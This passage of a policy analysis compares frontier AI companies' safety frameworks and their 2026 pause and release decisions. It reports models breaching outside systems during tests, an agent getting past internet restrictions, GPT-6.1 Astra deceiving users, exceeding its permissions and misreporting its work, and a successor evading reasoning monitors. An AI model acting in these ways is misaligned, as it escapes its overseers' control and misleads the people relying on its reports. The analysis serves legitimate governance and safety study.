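No known change since then has restored the promise. Version 3.4, from July 2026, repeats the argument about competitors almost word for word, including the statement that the feared situation hasn't arisen. According to Anthropic's notes on version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. These powers could make it harder to hide a weak argument for continuing, but they don't include ordering a halt. The changes listed in the August risk report concern thresholds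 and the coverage, redaction and review of risk reports.

### Was the old promise unconditional?

Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic defended the change in an essay, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, on the forum LessWrong. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

A commenter under the essay disagreed, arguing that if Anthropic had meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have written that. In the commenter's view, the old policy was clear about when Anthropic would pause and read as an unconditional commitment, so making it conditional was a "massive" change.

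The May 2025 text gives each side some support. The old promise had an exception for competitors, but Anthropic had to point to a particular competitor's conduct before using it. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if another developer posed a serious risk to the world and had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it lowered its safeguards, it would have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

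Anthropic previously had to stop unless it could establish that a rival was behaving dangerously, but under the rewritten policy it can continue unless someone inside the company makes a persuasive case for stopping. This reverses the default when neither case can be made, which is a large change even if both policies would lead to the same decision in a real race.

In thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin lists the change among reasons to doubt the company, alongside its heavy spending on accelerating AI research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing costly steps the company had taken for safety, including strict biology filters and a delay to its Mythos model. thezvi accepts that these steps were costly, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced the company to take them.

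Amodei's examples are evidence that Anthropic sometimes slows down without a binding promise. They don't replace the promise, because outsiders can't tell in advance when the company will slow down or for how long. But a promise that a company will abandon under pressure is also a poor guide to its behaviour, and it may mislead people who rely on it. Anthropic's current policy probably describes what the company would do more accurately.

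### When the rules depend on competitors

OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that adjusting wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

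The first requirement may be hard to meet. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, describes OpenAI's complaint that it has to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards. If that is true, OpenAI can't easily confirm that other labs' standards are lower. Anthropic has the opposite problem, because its conditional commitments apply only if it is confident that its rivals are being careful.

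Google DeepMind's allowance is broader because it can apply even if no rival has released anything dangerous. Version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, says some safeguards have much less value to society unless the whole field adopts them. Google DeepMind treats these safeguards as recommendations to the industry and says its own adoption may depend on what others do.

Meta's dependence on competitors is less obvious. It comes from the "uniquely enable" test in its definition of a Critical model. On a literal reading, if a rival has already released a model that makes an attack possible, Meta's model does not uniquely enable that attack and might count only as High. Meta would still have to reduce the risk to Moderate before release, but the restrictions on developing a Critical model might not apply.

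"Uniquely" could also mean compared with a world without frontier AI. Meta uses that comparison to define its cyber scenarios, so it may have intended the same here. Meta could remove the ambiguity by naming the baseline.

### Marginal risk compared with what?

These clauses all rely on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. *Marginal Risk Relative to What?* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) distinguishes the baselines companies can use to measure it. For a halt clause, the most important difference is whether the baseline is fixed or moves as other companies release models.

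OpenAI measures its biology threshold against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. But when its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models. Another company's release could therefore weaken the case for safeguards on an OpenAI model without changing that model's rating.

A good argument for a moving baseline is that if anyone can download a model that helps with a particular attack, blocking the same help in another model prevents few attacks and inconveniences legitimate users. But this approach becomes a problem when companies use one another as the baseline.

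In an invented example, companies A and B each have a filter that lets through 5% of harmful requests. Twenty criminal groups a year each attempt one attack, using whichever model has the weaker filter. As in the earlier worked example, an attempt that gets past the filter succeeds 0.5% of the time. Each company allows the share of harmful requests its filter lets through to exceed its rival's by up to one percentage point.

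| Step | A lets through | B lets through | Yearly risk of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 5% | 0.50% |
| A loosens | 6% | 5% | 0.60% |
| B loosens | 6% | 7% | 0.70% |
| A loosens | 8% | 7% | 0.80% |
| B loosens | 8% | 9% | 0.90% |
| A loosens | 10% | 9% | 1.00% |
| B loosens | 10% | 11% | 1.09% |

Each step adds about 0.1 percentage points, which either company could reasonably call a small marginal risk. After six steps, the total risk has more than doubled and exceeds a tolerance of 1%. Neither company has broken a rule, and the rule would still allow the next step.

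A fixed baseline prevents this. If both companies measured from the starting point and allowed a total increase of 0.2 points, they would have to stop after the second step.

OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than its rival would also help. If A and B both followed it, neither could loosen first, because doing so would make it the less protective company. The requirement is weaker when safeguards are hard to compare. If A has the better filter and B has the better identity checks, each could sincerely believe its own protection is stronger overall, and the loosening could begin again.

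The argument for a moving baseline is also stronger for misuse than for a model that causes harm on its own. A criminal who already has one suitable model may gain little from a second. But a second misaligned model adds to the risk from the first, so a company can't discount the risk from its own model because a rival's model is also dangerous.

### Would a lone pause make the world safer?

Anthropic argues against pausing alone partly because a developer that did so would fall behind. It would have less access to the most capable models, so it could do less useful safety research on them, and it might also have less influence on policy.

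This may be right, but the fact that competitors will carry on is not enough to show it. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are both about to build a dangerous kind of model. The careful one has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe with it this year, and the careless one has an independent 6% chance. If both continue, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 7.9%. If the careful developer pauses for the year, the chance falls to 6%.

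With these invented numbers, the pause helps unless the careful developer would reduce its rival's risk from 6% to below about 4.1% by continuing. It might do this by inventing safeguards that the rival copies, or by persuading governments to require them. It could also use its own models to strengthen other people's defences. The main uncertainty is how much any of this would help, which Anthropic doesn't estimate in the explanation of its policy.

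The pause could also change how a careless rival behaves. The rival might slow down once nobody is close behind, which would strengthen the case for pausing. Or it might hurry to win the customers that the careful developer can no longer serve, which would weaken the case.

Another difficulty is that any company can think of itself as the careful one. If five developers each believe the other four are more reckless, each can use the argument to justify continuing, and none will pause. The argument supports only a company that is safer than its rivals by a measure outsiders can check.

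The argument against pausing alone is much stronger for long or open-ended halts than for short ones. Mathur reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind theirs. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival could pause for six weeks and still be in front, but it would lose the lead if it had to wait a year for safeguards that nobody had invented yet.

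Anthropic seems to accept this in practice. Nine months after dropping its promise, it postponed pre-training by at least six weeks on its own initiative, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI also stopped some of its most advanced work in 2026 and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Both companies evidently thought a limited pause was worthwhile.

A compromise would be to promise short pauses unconditionally and make only longer ones depend on what competitors do. For example, a company could commit to stop for up to six weeks whenever a model reaches its highest threshold, while it tested its safeguards and found out what its rivals were doing. If it then wanted to resume without adequate safeguards, it would have to publish its evidence that stopping for longer would increase overall risk. This would preserve some of the value of committing in advance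 without requiring the company to give up its place at the frontier.

Longer halts probably need an agreement that also covers competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic both now want common rules. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit, so that cautious developers aren't at a disadvantage. Their proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits. Common rules would also make some precautions less demanding. Anthropic bases its recommended security level on the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide regime, so developers inside it wouldn't have to guard against theft by one another.

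## What companies decided when thresholds were reached

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, meaning that without human direction it could exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems or carry out new kinds of attack. The framework then in force, version 2 from April 2025, required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Over the next four weeks, OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra, rated the model Critical and released it.

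### The argument in July

By then, people outside OpenAI were already arguing that one of its models had passed the threshold. In July, two OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Anthropic later found that its own models had breached outside organisations in a similar way.

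Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, asked three people who follow these policies whether OpenAI's unreleased model had reached the Critical threshold. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, thought the model appeared to meet the definition, and asked whether OpenAI disputed that. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, thought a plain reading of the framework supported the same conclusion. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network wanted OpenAI to explain how the threshold works if this case didn't cross it.

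Johnson also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The framework's definition requires working attacks "of all severity levels", and he thought this might mean showing that a model can take deep control of a computer's operating system. It also requires attacks on "many" hardened systems, which is hard to establish from one incident. The alternative definition is easier to satisfy, since it requires only that a model, given a general goal, plan and carry out a new strategy against hardened targets. But somebody still has to judge whether the targets were hardened and the strategy was new.

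OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating. A spokesperson said the company was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. On 7 August, OpenAI partly answered the questions by writing that it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. On 1 September, it described Astra as the first model it was designating Critical, which implies that it never rated the unreleased model Critical.

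By September, OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased model, according to Fortune (2026). The deactivation stopped work on the model at least as completely as the halt clause would have, although OpenAI didn't describe it in its August announcements as an application of the framework. The deactivation also left unclear how OpenAI interprets the threshold, which matters for every later model.

The framework does not require a new rating after an incident. It does call for OpenAI to consider all available evidence when it rates a model, and it has a fast track for urgent changes in the company's understanding of a model's safety. Either provision would have allowed OpenAI to rate the unreleased model in July.

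### An earlier dispute about High

The July incident also revived a disagreement about which safeguards OpenAI needs at the lower threshold. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Critics said the company lacked the misalignment safeguards that its framework requires for large-scale internal use of such a model. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that it needs these safeguards only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability.

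Those words appear in the framework's column describing the risk, but the neighbouring column, which lists the required safeguards, has no such condition. OpenAI's interpretation is possible, because a safeguard only makes sense as a response to a risk, but the literal wording better supports the critics.

Johnson pointed out that the models involved in July clearly had long-range autonomy, so the exception no longer applied. OpenAI's listed safeguards against a misaligned model include a second AI that monitors the first. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the unreleased model because it had underestimated the model's capabilities. Whether that broke the rule depends on whether a large test counts as "large-scale internal deployment", a term the framework doesn't define.

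This is also a failure of measurement. OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered most dangerous, so underestimating the model's capability also led it to supervise the model too little.

### 7 August: "cannot rule out"

OpenAI acted quickly once it thought Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. It ran the decisive tests in the few days before its announcement and reached its conclusion the night before. It tightened security for Astra, began monitoring all agents built on the model, and paused internal activity involving Astra that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) emphasises that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

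The framework requires a halt when a model has reached Critical, and added safeguards during development when OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach it. It has no rule for a model that may already have reached Critical. In 2025, OpenAI was similarly unsure whether ChatGPT agent had reached High in biology, and treated it as High. If OpenAI had treated Astra as Critical in the same way, the halt clause would have applied from 7 August. Instead, it followed something close to the rule for forecasts.

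Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. But the framework required slowing down only if Astra hadn't reached the threshold. If Astra had reached it, OpenAI had to "halt further development".

OpenAI has a reasonable defence even if Astra was already Critical. The clause requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, and the 7 August announcement listed several safeguards, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger encryption of the model. If these were sufficient, the required halt began and ended that day.

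OpenAI was also stricter than the clause in one way, because it resumed an activity only after that activity met the new requirements, not as soon as they were written down. On 18 August, OpenAI reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. However, work that already met the requirements never stopped, and OpenAI didn't say what share of the total this was.

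### 18 August: the two-week pause

In its 18 August announcement, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as the first time OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

On 1 September, OpenAI said it had paused this training after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen isolation, monitoring and alignment training. The dates also suggest that the finding about Astra did not cause the pause. OpenAI wrote about the pause in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause was over by then, it had started by about 4 August, two or three days before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra.

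OpenAI was less direct at the time. According to Forlini, it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had made them more urgent. Both statements could be true if OpenAI had already planned some of the safeguards and the incident persuaded it to stop training while it installed them.

OpenAI went beyond its framework's requirements both when it paused after the incident and when it kept its largest planned training run on hold. It held the run because it wanted more evidence from smaller runs that its models were behaving as intended. Version 2 of the framework has no such requirement for starting a run. The company acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework.

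On 28 August, OpenAI restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, it announced that the current version was Critical. OpenAI's framework calls for a halt at that level, but the company says it had put new safety and security requirements in place before the restart. If those requirements met "a Critical standard", the restart complied with the framework. Outsiders cannot check this because OpenAI had never published such a standard.

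### 1 September: the Critical rating

OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and expert tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. It also found two flaws that nobody had reported.

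The expert tests were probably more important, since a perfect score on known flaws can't show that a model finds new ones. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra combined several flaws it had found to go from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. It also broke out of a hardened browser.

This evidence falls a little short of the framework's literal wording. According to OpenAI's summary, Astra meets the definition of Critical that involves exploiting unknown flaws in "many" systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system. OpenAI appears to have interpreted the threshold cautiously, which is right when there is doubt about a dangerous capability.

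It's less clear whether OpenAI had been equally cautious in July. Full control of an operating system is close to what Johnson thought a Critical rating might require, so OpenAI could argue that Astra had demonstrated something the earlier models hadn't. But it hasn't published that argument, or any comparison of the unreleased model with Astra.

### 3 September: a restricted release

OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the rating, calling it the most capable model it had ever broadly deployed (OpenAI, 2026). According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, the public version would help with defensive tasks such as checking code for security problems but blocked more advanced work such as creating exploits. OpenAI gave a small group of testers access to the blocked functions and planned to extend that access to approved defenders through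 a programme called Daybreak.

These limits also had a downside for ordinary customers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that the safeguards could mistakenly block legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

Restricting access is one of the safeguards the framework suggests, so this part of the decision followed the written rules. But the rules contain no standard for releasing a Critical model. The framework's general requirement is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards met this requirement. Its detailed examples of safeguards are for models at High. When version 2 of the framework first appeared, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised it for generally not setting a level of assurance that the safeguards had to reach.

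OpenAI did publish some figures that work as control indicators. In its tests of attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This cut the share that got through by about four fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. But an attacker making ten independent attempts would still have about a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra's refusals (1 − 0.915^10).

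This overstates the danger, because refusals are only one layer of protection. OpenAI also uses filters, refuses more requests from accounts it considers high-risk, and investigates suspicious use. A go/no-go decision should depend on how much harmful use gets past all the layers combined, but the announcement doesn't include that figure. Under the framework, staff are supposed to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, but OpenAI published the 91.5% without saying what score Astra needed.

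The evidence about Astra's own behaviour is mixed. OpenAI built a test based on the July incident. The test gives a model very hard tasks, and the model can try to break into surrounding systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of tests, and Astra never did. How reassuring this is depends on the number of tests. After 20 tests without an attempt, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

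The UK's AI Security Institute got a less favourable result. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised software supply-chain attacks in the institute's simulations. This may be because OpenAI had trained Astra especially to respect explicit restrictions, which may help less when nobody has stated one. Whatever the cause, OpenAI's own test can't support a general claim that Astra was less likely to attack outside systems.

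OpenAI's announcements on 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't mention a recommendation from its Safety Advisory Group (SAG), which under the framework should have reviewed the model and its safeguards. The framework doesn't require OpenAI to publish the recommendation, but without it, outsiders can't easily know whether the chief executive followed the group's advice.

The table compares each step with version 2 of the framework.

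| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements | Extra safeguards if it forecasts Critical; a halt if the model has reached it | Fits the rule for forecasts; no rule covers a model that may already be Critical |
| By 18 August | Paused some training for two weeks and held its largest run | No specific response to an incident | More than the framework required |
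| 28 August | Restarted the largest run | A halt at Critical until it has specified safeguards | Fits if the new requirements met a Critical standard |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical | A judgement based on all the evidence | Fits, with a cautious interpretation of "many" |
| 3 September | Released Astra with restricted cyber functions | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | Outsiders can't check this without a stated standard |

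### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI decided not to release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the model's behaviour in alignment tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company had planned to launch the model in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not.

OpenAI shelved the release of its next-generation model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it described its work to users. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, and in some tests it didn't accurately disclose what it had done. Mint also reports that it sometimes continued tasks without asking permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe.

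The model had improved at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and obeying restrictions. Training an agent to work around obstacles can also teach it to work around restrictions, since both get in the way of finishing the task.

No published threshold required OpenAI to shelve the model. None of the framework's thresholds covers honesty or staying within permissions. The closest match is "Undermining Safeguards", a research category that covers deception and sabotage of safeguards. OpenAI hasn't set a level for this category at which it would withhold a model.

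The research category has some effect when a model is also High or Critical in another area. OpenAI's case for its safeguards must then hold up despite any tendency the model has to undermine them. This requirement probably applied to GPT-6.1 Astra because it succeeded a Critical model.

But OpenAI could have met that requirement without fixing the behaviour. The framework lists five claims that the company can use to argue that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm:

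- the model can't carry out such a task by itself;
- it has good values;
- it follows instructions reliably;
- people and other AI systems supervise it effectively;
- it lacks the access it would need.

One of these arguments can be enough if the evidence is strong. Misleading users weakens the case that a model has good values and follows instructions. OpenAI could still have argued that close supervision and restricted access made the model safe to release. The SAG could have found that argument too weak and recommended against release, so shelving the model was consistent with the framework even though no threshold triggered the decision.

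The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes withhold a model for a reason outside its published thresholds, but it is weaker evidence that the company will accept a large commercial loss for safety. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work, so some of the same findings would also give a company a commercial reason to delay a release. OpenAI also stopped only the release, and planned to investigate the problem and keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

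### GPT-6.2 Astra and the missing pass mark

OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The model's system card shows why an unpublished standard is a problem. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model behaved much like the original Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

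Poor reporting was one of the two reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The problem may well have been smaller in GPT-6.2 Astra, or OpenAI may have considered this kind of omission less serious than the earlier deception. But the framework sets no minimum standard for honest reporting, so readers can't tell from it why one model failed and the other passed.

GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than the original Astra, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi concludes that such monitoring will soon be of little value where it matters most, if it isn't already, though he accepts that for now monitors could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. These results alone don't support so strong a conclusion. But monitoring is one of the main safeguards OpenAI added after July, so if a model evades it more often, there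 should be stronger evidence that the other safeguards work.

At least one control indicator led OpenAI to change a product before release. The company found that GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol, were easier than before to persuade to ignore their restrictions, so it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. thezvi says this only partly solved the problem.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI released with a High rating for AI self-improvement. OpenAI tested for self-improvement with tasks such as diagnosing failed experiments, writing faster programs for its chips, and speeding up the training of a small language model. These tasks cover only parts of a researcher's job, but thezvi considers them good enough when combined with staff's experience using the model.

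When a model is rated High in self-improvement, version 2 of OpenAI's framework requires only security controls. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring for misalignment and strengthened containment for internal training and testing. It tightened access to the model version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests, which at launch it planned to offer only to a separately approved group.

In biology, OpenAI has begun preparing for models that reach Critical by developing four scenarios to help it decide on safeguards. This follows its written rule to start work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Starting early is especially useful here because a Critical rating in biology would also call for a halt. In cybersecurity, OpenAI did much of this work after it suspected that Astra was Critical.

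These ratings also show that OpenAI was still using the levels from version 2 in mid-November, three months after announcing that it would revise the framework. In its rules of 18 November, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG, whereas under version 2 the SAG reviews every deployment the framework covers. The new wording may simply reflect that OpenAI now makes more decisions during research. If it also applies to releases, it gives the SAG a smaller role.

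### Indicators and incidents

The table shows whether an indicator or an incident prompted each of the main decisions of 2026. Unlike an incident, an indicator can prompt a decision before anyone suffers harm.

| Decision | What prompted it | Published threshold involved |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses research use of its frontier models with code or internet tools, July | Incident | None |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks, summer | Incident | None |
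| OpenAI pauses Astra work that falls short on security, August | Indicator | Critical, cybersecurity |
| OpenAI holds its largest training run until 28 August | Both | Critical, cybersecurity, in part |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber functions, September | Indicator | Critical, cybersecurity |
| OpenAI stops work with its most capable models, September | Incident | None |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Indicator | None |
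| Anthropic postpones pre-training, November | No incident, according to Amodei | None stated |

OpenAI's broadest stops all followed incidents. Its test results led to narrower measures, such as pausing some of the work on one model or withholding one release. This may be because staff can debate whether a test's tasks were realistic and whether the threshold really applies, but they can't dispute that a model can do something it has already done in an incident.

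A more favourable explanation is that by the time OpenAI had doubts about Astra, it had already paused training and begun to strengthen its systems because of the July incident, so there was less left to stop after the August finding. A handful of decisions at one company can't show which explanation is right.

On 20 September, an agent that OpenAI was training got past the company's restrictions on internet access. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI's new rules for responding to alarms give staff 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alert or pause the activity. If this alert had top priority, staff exceeded that limit by about two hours.

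Even so, the monitoring worked much better than in July, when, according to Fortune, OpenAI didn't learn of the Hugging Face breach until a week after it happened. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports. OpenAI's "Control Room" can now carry out a stop order quickly, but it can't shorten the time staff take to decide whether to issue one.

The September pause was unrelated to GPT-6.1 Astra's failure in alignment tests, although OpenAI announced the two within days of each other. Mint reports that the pause involved a different model. On the available evidence, Astra had not escaped its restrictions, and OpenAI did not need an incident to shelve it.

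Anthropic's decisions are harder to classify. Amodei lists a delay to the company's Mythos model among its costly steps for safety, but a test result, an incident or something else could have caused it. Twenty days after telling the US financial regulator that it had met its threshold for automated research, Anthropic announced that it was postponing pre-training. The timing suggests a connection, but Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the postponement doesn't show that the threshold did. Anthropic's policy doesn't require a pause at that threshold, so if the threshold prompted the postponement, the company did more than its policy required.

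## Legal duties and independent assessments

The EU and California have begun to turn frontier safety frameworks from voluntary promises into legal duties, and New York will follow in January 2027. None of their rules limits how capable or risky a model may be. Companies still choose their own thresholds, but the law requires them to write these down and, to varying degrees, justify and follow them.

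### The EU Code of Practice

Under the EU's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market. A model is presumed to pose such risks if training it took more than 10^25 operations. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

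Signing the code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists seven of the twelve companies with published frameworks as signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, which signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta isn't on the list, but it still has to comply with the AI Act and must prove this in some other way.

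The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires every signatory with a model in this class to consider at least four risks: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the signatory must define "systemic risk tiers", which work like KRI thresholds. The tiers must be measurable and describe what a model can do, and they can also include its tendencies or risk estimates. The model must not yet have reached the highest tier.

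The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method keeps the risk acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case the model improves after testing, the tests missed something, or users get around the safeguards. In its framework, the company must also describe the safeguards required at each tier and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far.

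Under the code's go/no-go rule, a company may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has found the risks acceptable. If they aren't acceptable, or if the company can foresee that they soon won't be, it must fix this before proceeding. It can withhold, restrict or withdraw the model and add safeguards, and must then reassess the risks from the start.

This rule also covers cases like Astra's in early August 2026, when OpenAI couldn't tell whether the model had reached the Critical threshold. Under the code, a company that is unsure of a model's rating must still show that the risk is acceptable, with a margin for that uncertainty.

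However, the code doesn't define "acceptable". Suppose two companies use the same set of hacking tasks. One sets its top tier at 20% of tasks solved and the other at 80%. Both tiers are measurable, so a regulator who thought 80% was too high would have to challenge the second company's reasoning. That could be difficult, because the code lets companies state their risk estimates in words such as "moderate".

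The EU's AI Office oversees these models for the Commission. By the time a company releases a model, it must normally give the office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, what could change that conclusion, and how the company made its decision. The report includes at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, so that officials can judge what the scores mean. The public gets only a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

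The code also has rules for three of the weaknesses described in earlier sections:

- **Separate risk officers.** A company can meet part of its duty on internal responsibilities by giving an executive the job of monitoring risk, provided that this person doesn't also run research or products.
- **Outside testing after release.** Companies must give independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe to one that has already passed. They normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.
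- **Incidents.** A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. For serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the limit is two days.

The code exempts a company from its security requirements for any model less capable than one anybody can already download. This is reasonable for theft, because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. But it also means that one company's open release can remove the security requirements for every less capable model on the market.

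The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, for instance by demanding information or recalling a model. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra five days after these powers were due to begin.

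### How OpenAI applies the code

In the EU, OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework serves as the public summary of the framework that the company must show the AI Office in full.

OpenAI has three tiers for cyberattacks and for weapons of mass destruction. Tier 1 covers models that offer little more than public sources do, or that give experts some help. Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow the wording of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes these tiers as measurable, but their wording, like that of the originals, requires interpretation.

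The definition of serious harm has changed much more than the tiers. The Preparedness Framework defines it as thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the Frontier Governance Framework includes any single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a definition that closely follows California law. If OpenAI had derived its tiers from the amount of harm it wanted to prevent, a much lower threshold for harm should have led to lower tiers. The tiers' wording hardly changed, which suggests that OpenAI didn't derive them this way.

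The cyber tiers also have a problem under the code, which requires at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The highest, Tier 3, is defined as essentially the Critical threshold, which OpenAI decided Astra had met. OpenAI couldn't have missed this problem after September. To comply, it would need a fourth cyber tier, either in a newer version or in the full framework that only the AI Office sees.

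For loss of control, a Tier 2 model works about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. A Tier 3 model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and is so stealthy that monitoring can't reliably show whether it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. Tier 3 would be particularly hard to measure because a model that had reached it would also be good at hiding its capabilities.

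Harmful manipulation has a heading among the risk tiers but no tiers under it. OpenAI argues that monitoring a model in use is a better defence against influence campaigns than testing it before release. This may be true, since the effect of a campaign depends on how many people it reaches. But the code requires tiers for the four risks it lists, including manipulation, and allows alternatives only for other risks.

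OpenAI judges the evidence cautiously, treating a one-time test result as the minimum a model can do because better tools may later reveal more capabilities. If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI won't deploy the model unless it adds enough safeguards. The framework doesn't define that level or specify whether a Tier 3 model could ever fall below it. It also doesn't match particular safeguards to particular tiers, unlike the Preparedness Framework, which specifies safeguards for High models.

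### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

These companies must write a framework, publish it on their websites and comply with it. The California Legislature's *California § 22757.12* (2025) lets each company choose its own thresholds, since it requires the framework to describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds "used by" the company itself. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, like OpenAI's, specifies an amount of harm. It doesn't set a maximum probability for that harm, so it determines which risks a framework must cover but not how high those risks may be.

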